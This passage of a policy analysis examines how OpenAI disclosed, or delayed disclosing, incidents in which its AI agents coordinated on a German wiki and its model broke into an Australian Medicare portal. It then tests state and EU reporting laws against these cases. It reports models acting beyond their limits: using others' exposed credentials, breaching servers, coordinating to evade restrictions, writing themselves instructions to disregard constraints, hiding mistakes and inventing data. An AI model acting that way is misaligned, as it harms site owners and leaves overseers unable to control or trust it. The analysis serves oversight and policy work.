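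A few were more serious. According to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026), software developer Kenneth DeGraff found agents had collected access keys that people had left exposed online, then used them to get crime statistics from an FBI website. The statistics were public, but the agents used other people's credentials without permission. Von Arx's group later counted credible finds on 23 more sites and warned that every estimate was incomplete.

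### What OpenAI knew

On 21 June, visitors from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI began reading the wiki in a pattern that looked human. The researchers attribute another 42 addresses to OpenAI employees because their activity was similar. The agents stopped editing the day after the first visit. On 26 June, 33 of the addresses visited, accounting for 30% of the page views that the researchers attribute to OpenAI employees.

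The visits and the addresses are on record, but it is only inferred from the timing that the visitors understood what they were seeing and then stopped the agents. The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days, and they stopped one day after OpenAI's staff arrived. They may have stopped for an unrelated reason, such as the task being due to finish that day, but that would be quite a coincidence. Even in that case, the staff had still seen the pages.

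It is less clear who else in the company knew. The researchers first wrote that "OpenAI found out about this", then later changed it to "OpenAI employees found out about this". The second claim is narrower and better supported, because the engineers responsible for a task could have stopped it without telling the executives. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials learned of the incident weeks before the September publication and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Both accounts may be true, but neither establishes when Altman learned of the incident or whether the staff who wrote OpenAI's August report knew about it.

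After the Hugging Face attack, two Democratic members of Congress, Greg Casar and Pat Ryan, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports Ryan as saying that the company refused to answer their questions. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates OpenAI's reply to 31 August and calls it a cover-up, arguing that question 13 clearly asked about events of this kind. A refusal is less serious than a misleading answer, because the questioner at least knows that the question hasn't been answered, but either way the lawmakers would have had to learn about the wiki from someone else.

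On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before 4 September, OpenAI had told one regulator while keeping the public uninformed, which is a form of tiered disclosure. Otherwise, the Commission learned about the incident no earlier than newspaper readers did.

The people who ran the affected sites had not been told either. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer, provides hosting and software for DSEWiki and five other wikis that the agents used. He said OpenAI had not contacted him, according to a report that the stock exchange operator Euronext carried after the story broke. The moderator had been deleting pages by hand without knowing where they came from. An early message from OpenAI would have let the hosts look for damage and block the route the agents had used.

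### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI's main defence is that the incident was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений*, a Russian summary of the Reuters story, reports the company's view that the incident therefore did not belong in the report on that attack. OpenAI is probably right that different agents were involved, and the researchers agree. But anyone trying to explain the attack would want to know whether other agents had behaved similarly elsewhere. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, so their report could not cover this either.

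The company also denied obstructing its own inquiry. Four people told Reuters that some investigators wanted to examine a broader pattern of agent activity more closely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. A spokesperson said claims that "our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". Willison calls this denial quite narrow. It does not cover resistance from anyone outside the legal team or the decision not to publish. Reuters' sources are anonymous and may have had their own disputes with management, so outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the internal correspondence.

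When Reuters first asked for comment, OpenAI complained that neither Reuters nor the researchers would let it read the report before publication. That was a fair reason not to respond to particular findings, but OpenAI did not need to read the report to disclose what its employees had seen in June.

In its statement of 5 September, OpenAI said the incident was a case of misalignment similar to others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company said it was "past time" to define one. There is some truth in both points. In July, for example, OpenAI had described how its long-horizon model posted results to a public software project against instructions. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also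 reported incidents months after they happened. However, OpenAI did not need a standard to disclose the wiki incident. If the incident really resembled earlier cases, disclosing it would have done the company little harm.

Evidence of the incident had been on the public internet since May, but outsiders did not recognise it until late August. Willison could not see why anyone would try to cover up an incident when the evidence was already public, but public evidence is little help to overseers unless they have a reason to look for it. It does allow a later check, which made OpenAI's decision unusually easy to expose. If the agents had used only an internal server, outsiders would have found nothing.

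### One event disclosed and another withheld

OpenAI published a great deal about one event in the same summer that it said nothing publicly about another. It called its August document a "full technical incident report" and invited outside investigators to examine the attack. This differs from the other cases covered so far, where one can often argue that a company was slow, a document was incomplete or a rule was vague.

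That report can mislead even if everything in it is true, because a reader would assume that the company had mentioned any similar episode it knew about.

OpenAI's August report disclosed some of what happened before the attack, including that agents had been communicating on an internal server since May. Including the wiki incident would have revealed that agents had also coordinated during ordinary searches, that they had done so on outsiders' websites, and that some OpenAI employees had apparently seen this weeks before the attack.

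The kind of task matters most. The Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so an overseer could reasonably blame the test. An overseer who did so might restrict hacking tests and leave other work alone. The wiki agents were looking up public statistics, so an overseer who knew about them would have had reason to require monitoring whenever many agents work at once with internet access. The kind of task is a control-relevant variable because knowing it could change the overseer's decision.

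A rough calculation shows how much the missing event could matter. Suppose a regulator who knows only about Hugging Face thinks it 60% likely that unsanctioned coordination comes mainly from hacking tests, and 40% likely that it can arise in many kinds of task. If an event like the wiki incident had a 2% chance of occurring under the narrow explanation and a 20% chance under the broad one, then after learning of it the regulator should put the probability of the broad explanation at

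(0.4 × 0.20) ÷ (0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.02) ≈ 87%

These numbers are illustrative, and the answer depends on how much better the broad explanation predicts the event. If the chances were 10% and 20%, the probability would rise only from 40% to 57%.

The wiki incident is good evidence that agents will coordinate and evade restrictions without being assigned to hack anything. It is much weaker evidence about how far they would go. The search agents mostly edited a site that anyone may edit, and their tasks rewarded sharing answers, so the incident does not show that they would have attacked a company.

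Von Arx has said she doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. She may be right, but the claim is hard to support, because the attack began less than three weeks after the wiki edits stopped and OpenAI's staff already had the most important information. A security alert on 27 June also flagged unusual network activity, but the staff who responded traced it to evaluations and let the run continue. Disclosure might have made more people inside the company take such signs seriously. It is easier to show that disclosure would have helped those who judged the attack afterwards, including the outside investigators when they negotiated their questions.

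### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose misalignment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and less frequent than ideal. It had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report or add them to a system card.

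The framework covers training, testing and deployment. The AZB's *OpenAI to Regularly Report AI Misbehavior in New Transparency Push* lists these subjects for future reports: unauthorised actions, coordination between models, attempts to evade oversight, and failures that raise doubts about existing safeguards. Any employee may flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish.

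Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

- Ready for disclosure: the case needs little further investigation, and OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- Minor investigation: the case needs more technical review, and OpenAI aims to publish within 12 business days.
- Larger investigation: the case is complex and may require a broader safety review or notice to third parties. It has no fixed time limit.

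OpenAI released six reports with the framework. Constantin notes in *Not solved* (2026) that all six involve unreleased research models or training runs. The dates below come mostly from Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and the delays are calculated from those dates.

| What the models did | Date | Days from discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|
| A model related to Astra added unauthorised instructions to the summaries it used to continue its work, including some to disregard its constraints | Discovered 9 August 2026 | 38 |
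| GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data | Discovered 9 July 2026 | 69 |
| A model used an exposed access key while looking for earnings figures, then made the figures up | Discovered 25 May 2026 | 114 |
| A model uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source | Discovered 25 May 2026 | 114 |
| Models used an internal software repository as a message board | Discovered 25 May 2026 | 114 |
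| Agents working together shared files through a public website, although the task allowed only local files | Took place in April 2026 | – |

By 25 May, OpenAI knew that models had uploaded a file to the internet and used someone else's access key while answering simple research questions, and that models had used shared software to pass messages. The same kinds of behaviour appeared together on the wiki the following month, before OpenAI had published any of these reports.

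### The wiki incident under the framework

The wiki incident would clearly have qualified for review, because the agents coordinated, acted without authorisation and tried to evade restrictions. Any employee who visited the wiki in June could have flagged it. The publication date would then have depended on the track. The table below applies the time limits to two possible starting dates and allows for the American public holiday on 3 July.

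| Starting date | Ready for disclosure | Minor investigation | Larger investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June, when the edits stopped | 30 June | 9 July | No limit |
| 26 June, when 33 OpenAI addresses visited | 7 July | 15 July | No limit |

If the attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July, as the researchers date it, OpenAI would have published before the attack in two of the four cases with a deadline, and on the day it began in another. In practice, the public learned about the wiki from someone other than OpenAI, 75 days after the first visit from an OpenAI address.

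However, OpenAI could well have chosen the larger investigation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) says this track is particularly for cases involving third parties, and that OpenAI would have placed the Hugging Face attack there. The wiki belonged to a third party, and the incident raised questions about OpenAI's network controls. Under the framework, OpenAI would then have had no publication deadline and could have stayed silent until September. The company might instead have chosen a faster track, since two of its first six reports involve uploads to outside websites.

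The framework is therefore weakest for the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for taking more time over them. If it had published the wiki's name and the editing method in June, others might have copied the agents before the hosts had protected their sites. But it could have published a short notice that its agents had written to outside websites during search tasks, and left the details for later. Requiring such a notice within 12 business days, on every track, would fix most of this weakness.

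### Strengths and limits of the reports

The framework improves on OpenAI's previous practice. The company says it will publish cases that it has not fully explained or fixed, which removes a common reason for delay. It also does not appear to require that a case caused harm, since several of the first six reports describe behaviour with no obvious victim. This makes the reports more useful as warnings, because overseers can respond to bad behaviour before it causes damage. The framework also covers unreleased models, which outsiders might otherwise learn about only when a system card is published.

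Allowing every employee to flag a case should help, because the person who notices a problem may not work on safety. But employees can only ask for publication. OpenAI's own staff decide whether an event counts as misalignment, which track it belongs in and whether the public should know. Even if they make these decisions honestly, they have an interest in the outcome, and readers see only the cases they approve.

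OpenAI could make these decisions easier to check without publishing sensitive details. Each quarter, it could report how many cases employees flagged, how many it assigned to each track, how many it declined to publish and how long the oldest unresolved case had been open. If employees flagged 100 cases and the company published six, an outside evaluator could ask to see a sample of the other 94. The company has said it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and that it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

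The reports also do not show how often misalignment occurs, as OpenAI warns. It found 27 altered summaries in the Astra-related case. That is about one in 370 if the model wrote 10,000 summaries, but about one in 370,000 if it wrote 10 million. An overseer might stop the training run at the first rate but accept the second. Anthropic's search for escaped agents found four incidents in about 481 million transcripts, so a rate can be calculated. OpenAI could add to each report the number of outputs it searched and an estimate of how many cases its search would miss.

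Finally, the framework applies only to incidents that someone at OpenAI notices. According to the Indian Express, a model uploaded a file in October 2025 in order to cite it. This is probably the case that OpenAI discovered on 25 May. If so, it went unnoticed for about seven months, and even a six-day limit would not have started until OpenAI discovered it. People outside a company can find some of the incidents it misses, but only where agents leave public traces, and the volunteers who found the later sites often could not tell whose agents had been there.

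## The Australian Medicare portal: a breach reported after 84 days

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models broke into an Australian government website, in the same week that the company's agents were filling the German wiki with messages. The agency Services Australia runs the site, which publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Unlike the wiki incident, which outsiders could discover from the wiki's public edit history, the Medicare breach left no public record. Services Australia learned of it only when OpenAI emailed on 10 September, a delay usually counted as 84 days.

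### What the model accessed

The experimental model was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. During training and testing, OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where it "scaled the fence", as deputy prime minister Richard Marles put it in SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

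According to OpenAI's email, the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

OpenAI has found no evidence that the model saw any individual's medical records. It has given two different accounts of what the model took. In the email of 10 September, it said the model had read parts of the program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. It also said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords, keys and similar means of entry). But *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes a later statement in which OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

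OpenAI may have discovered this after sending the email, or it may have used the word in two senses. An agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them. On 18 September, eight days after the email, officials were still telling their minister there was no evidence of access to credentials.

The same statement covers incidents at three other agencies, all less serious than the Medicare breach. In New South Wales, a model used a public crime map and received configuration data and operational logs. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system, although OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information was meant to be public. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public.

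### Three delays

The best record of what happened next is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released them in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. The first seven rows of the table follow Information Age's timeline of those documents and use Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The model enters the Medicare portal (18 June in the United States) |
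| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a national intelligence agency, at 5.26pm, and takes the portal offline at 6pm |
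| 16 September | ASD contacts OpenAI's Australian team |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public at the United Nations in New York |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises (29 September in Australia) |

The usual count of 84 days runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. Using one country's calendar for both dates gives 83 days. Of the 84 days, about 55 passed before OpenAI is known to have recorded the breach, and for the other 29 it knew and had not told the agency. It may have known for longer, since the documents show only that it had recorded the breach by 12 August.

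#### 55 days before OpenAI recorded the breach

OpenAI found the breach in a review of past training and tests that it began after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Without that attack, OpenAI might have found the breach much later or not at all. Information Age reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not emailed the agency.

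Nobody is known to have noticed the breach during this period, so nobody could repair the flaw in response to it. A reporting deadline would not have helped, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. To catch the breach earlier, OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely while they worked, or the agency would have had to notice strange commands on its own server.

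#### 29 days before OpenAI told the agency

This delay most clearly kept the agency from acting. Services Australia took the portal offline less than six days after the email arrived. If the email had arrived on 12 August and the agency had acted as quickly, the portal would have been offline by 18 August instead of 15 September. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach, and OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 34 of them.

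In most of the earlier cases, we have to guess what an overseer would have done with the missing fact. Here, the agency was told of the breach, confirmed it and shut the portal the same day, so the breach was clearly a control-relevant variable.

The agency also lost four weeks it could have spent looking for other intruders. Someone else could have used the same flaw without OpenAI's knowledge, and only the server's logs were likely to show it. Organisations often delete logs after a set period, so a search that starts late may find less. On 18 September, Services Australia's staff were still going through their logs to check that the model had done nothing beyond what OpenAI described.

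The government could not consider legal action either. After the breach became public, it set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. Marles said the breach "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Before 10 September, no Australian official had reason to open an inquiry or to ask OpenAI to preserve the model's transcripts, probably the best evidence of what it had done and why.

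OpenAI had better ways to reach the government than a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Marles met Sam Altman in September while acting as prime minister, and that Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it. If he didn't, OpenAI's security staff had either kept it from him or not thought it important enough to pass on, even though he was about to meet the government whose website had been breached.

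#### Nine days inside the government

OpenAI contributed to the last delay only through its choice of inbox. It wrote to the agency's inbox for public tips, which staff checked only once a day, although the agency's security operations centre works around the clock. OpenAI had reported a "security vulnerability", and staff handled the message like any other outside report of a flaw. They spent the next few days, including a weekend, confirming that the flaw was real.

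ASD learned of the breach on the sixth day, so not all the security services were uninformed for nine days. But the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office heard only on 19 September. The portal had been offline for four days by then, so this delay did little to hold up the repair, but it did delay a wider response. Services Australia could search its own systems, but the national bodies were better placed to check whether OpenAI's models had entered other agencies' systems and to warn those agencies.

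Officials escalated the breach slowly because they rated its impact "low", which was sensible if it involved no personal information or credentials, as OpenAI had told them. But the rating did not account for the intruder being an AI model. A model that breaks into a government server while looking up a statistic may do the same elsewhere, so the breach was more important as a warning than the damage to one portal suggested. A brief prepared for Gallagher on 18 September stated that the breach had no regulatory implications, but within a week her colleagues were discussing new laws.

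The government also wanted to control when the public found out. On 18 September, Gallagher's staff noticed press coverage of OpenAI's new disclosure framework and asked whether the company would soon publish the Medicare case under it. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, wrote that he would seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without mutual consent. He had a fair security reason while his staff were still repairing the portal, but it meant that the Australian public depended on two organisations for the news, and for several days neither was ready to release it.

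OpenAI had published six other cases of misbehaviour alongside the framework on 16 September but left this one out, although it had told a government about the breach six days earlier. The breach was more serious than several of the published cases.

### OpenAI's reason for waiting

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". At the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to the affected parties. He called its response "not good enough" and said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI had already apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its handling of the breach.

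The company was reviewing billions of training and test runs, and by early October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Working out exactly what a model did on somebody else's server takes time, and a wrong account could have sent the agency looking in the wrong place.

But OpenAI's account was still incomplete after the extra time. The five-paragraph email offered a briefing and gave an assurance about credentials that OpenAI's later statement contradicts. The agency would have been better off with a short message in August saying that a model had run commands on its server and that OpenAI did not yet know what the model had taken. That message would have been accurate, and it would have given the agency reason to change its credentials as a precaution.

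Security does not justify the wait either. Publishing the flaw before the agency had fixed it would have been reckless, but telling the agency privately would have carried very little of that risk.

### Early notice and false alarms

A drawback of Kwon's rule is that some early warnings will be wrong. A company that reviews billions of runs will find many events that look like intrusions but are ordinary visits to public pages. The two are hard to tell apart. In one case on its own list, OpenAI could not say how much of the Victorian data was meant to be open.

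A simple calculation shows when an early warning is worth sending. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected breach is real, *e* the expected cost of each extra day that a real breach goes unreported, *t* the number of days that early notice saves, and *c* the cost to the recipient of checking a false alarm. Early notice is better on average if

*p* × *e* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose waiting 29 days would remove every false alarm. If only one suspicion in five is real, early notice is worthwhile when 29 days of exposure would do more than four times as much harm as one false alarm (0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4). If nine in ten are real, it is worthwhile when the exposure would do more than a ninth as much harm as one false alarm.

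By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, so *p* was probably high. A false alarm would also have done only modest harm. Services Australia's security staff would have spent several days on it, and the agency might have taken a statistics website offline, which would have inconvenienced researchers but not interrupted anyone's medical care. A mistaken warning to a hospital or a payment system could do far more harm if it led the operator to shut something down.

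The formula doesn't account for how repeated false alarms affect recipients. An agency that gets a mistaken warning every week will soon read warnings less carefully. This is a bigger problem for a national body such as ASD, which might receive every warning for the country, than for a single website owner, who may hear from OpenAI once. Companies can reduce the problem by stating how confident they are and what the recipient should check first.

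Much of the argument no longer applies if a company sends two messages. Before sending the first, it needs to be reasonably sure that its model entered the system. Other questions, such as which files the model read and whether it left anything behind, can wait for the second. Recipients can help answer them because they hold the server's records and know which data should have been private.

### What OpenAI changed

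OpenAI says it has added network restrictions and monitoring to its research systems, including controls on live internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon said at the hearing that OpenAI will also notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, monitor new models more closely during training, and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. Kwon also said the company should go through the right channels, so that several parts of a government hear of an incident.

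Better monitoring could shorten the first delay, immediate notice would shorten the second, and notifying a national security body as well as the affected agency would have shortened the third. Outsiders will find the monitoring hardest to check. They can compare the date of a notice with the date a company says it discovered a breach, but they cannot easily tell how many breaches it has missed. The review was still under way when Kwon said OpenAI knew of no further incidents involving Australian websites.

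Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese, who had called the delay "way too long", said after the apology that OpenAI had been very constructive and open since the breach became public. His government wants OpenAI to invest in Australia, so it had a strong interest in good relations with the company, but he had also bluntly criticized its failings a few days before.

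### Other developers

Anthropic told the same hearing that it had looked for similar intrusions into Australian government systems and found none. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said it would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected one. That is a much better standard than 29 days, but the period still starts only when Anthropic detects an intrusion. The company did not notice until August that one of its models had reached the open internet in January.

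Google has faced criticism for a similar delay after its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI's 29 days is how long the affected agency waited, so the two delays are not directly comparable. The Australian public waited 42 days from the date by which OpenAI had recorded the breach, and then heard about it from their prime minister rather than from OpenAI.

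Unlike the Medicare breach, the Gemini case also raises the question of who should warn the victims when an outside laboratory runs the test. The laboratory may notice the intrusion first, but the developer understands the model better, so each could reasonably expect the other to give the warning. A reporting rule should therefore name one of them as responsible or require both to report.

### Australia's plans

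The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome it. Dedicated AI safety legislation may follow in 2027. *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*, Báo Mới's Vietnamese summary of press reports, says the government is also considering a specialised AI safety body and criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent certain offences. It says the standard of negligence and how to enforce the law against foreign companies are still undecided.

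The Medicare case suggests how a reporting rule should work. The deadline should run from the first record of a probable intrusion, because a company allowed to finish its investigation first can choose its own deadline. Reports should go to an office that reads them at all hours and must pass them to the other bodies that need them. They should also separate what the company has ruled out from what it has not yet checked. That distinction might have prevented the confusion over credentials.

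Criminal liability needs more care. OpenAI found this breach by searching old records, and Australia would probably not know about it otherwise. If a company risks prosecution for every intrusion it uncovers, its lawyers may advise it to look less hard. A law could limit this danger by punishing late reports more severely than intrusions that the company reported promptly and had taken reasonable precautions to prevent. It would also have to require companies to search their records, because a company that never searched would have nothing to report.

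## What the laws require companies to disclose, tested on the incidents

No American law clearly required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, the messages on the wiki or the attack on Hugging Face. Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly covers such events, so the main American rules are state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Only California's was in force when all three incidents happened, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents. OpenAI reported the wiki and Hugging Face incidents to the EU, though it may not have had to.

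### Three similar state laws

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on large developers, which it defines as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, use the same thresholds and much of the same wording.

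New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the signing of Illinois's SB 315 to 6 July 2026. The attack on Hugging Face began a few days later, so legislators in both states had defined an incident without that example.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
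|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
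| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
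| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| First annual public report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

In all three states, the penalty for failing to report an incident applies only to large developers. A smaller company with a very capable model has to report incidents too, but faces no fine under these acts if it doesn't.

When a deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, and a company could argue that it has discovered nothing until it finishes investigating. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the breach had qualified and all three laws had been in force, reports would have been due by 15 August in New York and Illinois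 and by 27 August in California. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

However, those reports would have gone to American state offices. None of the three acts requires a developer whose model enters a computer system to warn the system's owner. California and New York may pass incident reports on, but neither has to. SB 53 lets California send them to its legislature, its governor, its own agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", which might include an Australian agency.

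### Capabilities, safeguards and internal use

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds the company uses, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also follow the framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the company includes it.

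Developers must publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

This rule would have settled much of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro if it had existed in March 2025 and the model had exceeded the computing threshold. Google would have had to publish a summary of its results on the day of release, not five weeks later. The label "experimental" would have been a weak excuse, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. It would be hard to describe a release to the general public that way. OpenAI's defence that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" would have depended on how much computing power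 was used to train it, rather than on how it compared with its rivals. That test is clearer, but outsiders often don't know the figure.

The same definition also matters for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to some partners before it published anything. Anthropic's policy required a discussion of risks when it "publicly" deployed a model, but the California definition does not include that word. The transparency report was due when the first partner received the model if the early partners were mainly using it to secure their own software, but could be published later if they were mainly helping Anthropic evaluate it.

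The law requires only summaries and doesn't specify how detailed they must be. A company could comply without publishing individual scores, the dates of its tests or the names of its outside evaluators.

A large developer sends the state a summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, and the public has no right to see it. The acts don't specify what the summary must contain, so a developer could file every quarter and leave most of Charnock and colleagues' questions unanswered. California also lets a developer change the schedule by notifying the state in writing, whereas New York and Illinois must agree to the change.

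The state laws almost entirely omit two of the six control-relevant variables, deployment plans and the readability of a model's reasoning. Developers don't have to disclose deployment plans in advance, because the report that gives the release date can come out on the day of release. A company could also release a model whose chain of thought was useless to monitors and omit this from its transparency report, unless its own framework or risk assessment had made monitorability relevant.

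### Redactions and misleading statements

All three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the original for five years, which preserves the evidence for a later lawsuit. Nobody outside the company has to review the redactions at the time, so readers get less assurance than they did from METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report.

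The acts also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its framework. This ban is the closest they come to prohibiting selective opacity, because a true statement can mislead by omission. To apply it to OpenAI's August report on Hugging Face, which left out the wiki, a prosecutor would have to show that the omission misled readers about a risk of catastrophe. The ban also exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Because it covers only statements, a company is much safer saying nothing than publishing an incomplete account.

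### The three incidents under each definition

The three states count the same four kinds of event as a "critical safety incident". Two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but only if they result in death or bodily injury. Another is harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", where a catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The last covers models that deceive their developer.

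The European definition is broader in some respects. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act as covering an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

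The table applies both definitions to the three incidents, using the facts given in earlier sections.

| Test | Hugging Face, July 2026 | The wiki, May to July 2026 | Medicare portal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights that causes death or injury | No known injury | No known injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Far below the threshold | Far below the threshold | Far below the threshold |
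| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Control arguably lost; no known injury | Control arguably lost; no known injury | Control arguably lost; no known injury |
| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | Weak case | No known deception of OpenAI |
| **Reportable under SB 53** (in force) | Probably not | Almost certainly not | No |
| **Reportable under the RAISE Act** (not yet in force) | Probably not | Almost certainly not | No |
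| **Reportable under SB 315** (not yet in force) | Probably not | Almost certainly not | No |
| **Reportable under the EU AI Act** (in force, but the Commission could not yet enforce it) | Disputed; OpenAI reported it | Doubtful; OpenAI reported it | Probably not; no known effect in the EU |

Fischer and Presta similarly conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the American definition. This is because the definition depends mainly on how much harm has already occurred. California's attorney general has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", but under the state's reporting law, loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt.

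The financial threshold is also very high. If each breach of a company's systems cost the victim $10 million, a hundred breaches would do $1 billion of damage, but none would be reportable on financial grounds because the law considers each incident separately. The wording leaves some room to argue that smaller harm should count if it came from a risk that might have turned into a catastrophe, but the more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk has materialised only when the catastrophe has happened.

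Regulators can do little to prevent catastrophes if those are the only incidents they hear about. In SB 53's findings, the legislature describes timely incident reports as a way to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". The wiki was an emerging risk because it showed that agents would coordinate and evade restrictions during routine work. Yet OpenAI would not have had to report it, even if the company had fully understood it on the first day.

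### Models that deceive their developer

The fourth part of the American definition is the most useful as an early warning, because it requires no injury or damage. It has several conditions:

- the model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer
- it does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring
- this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour
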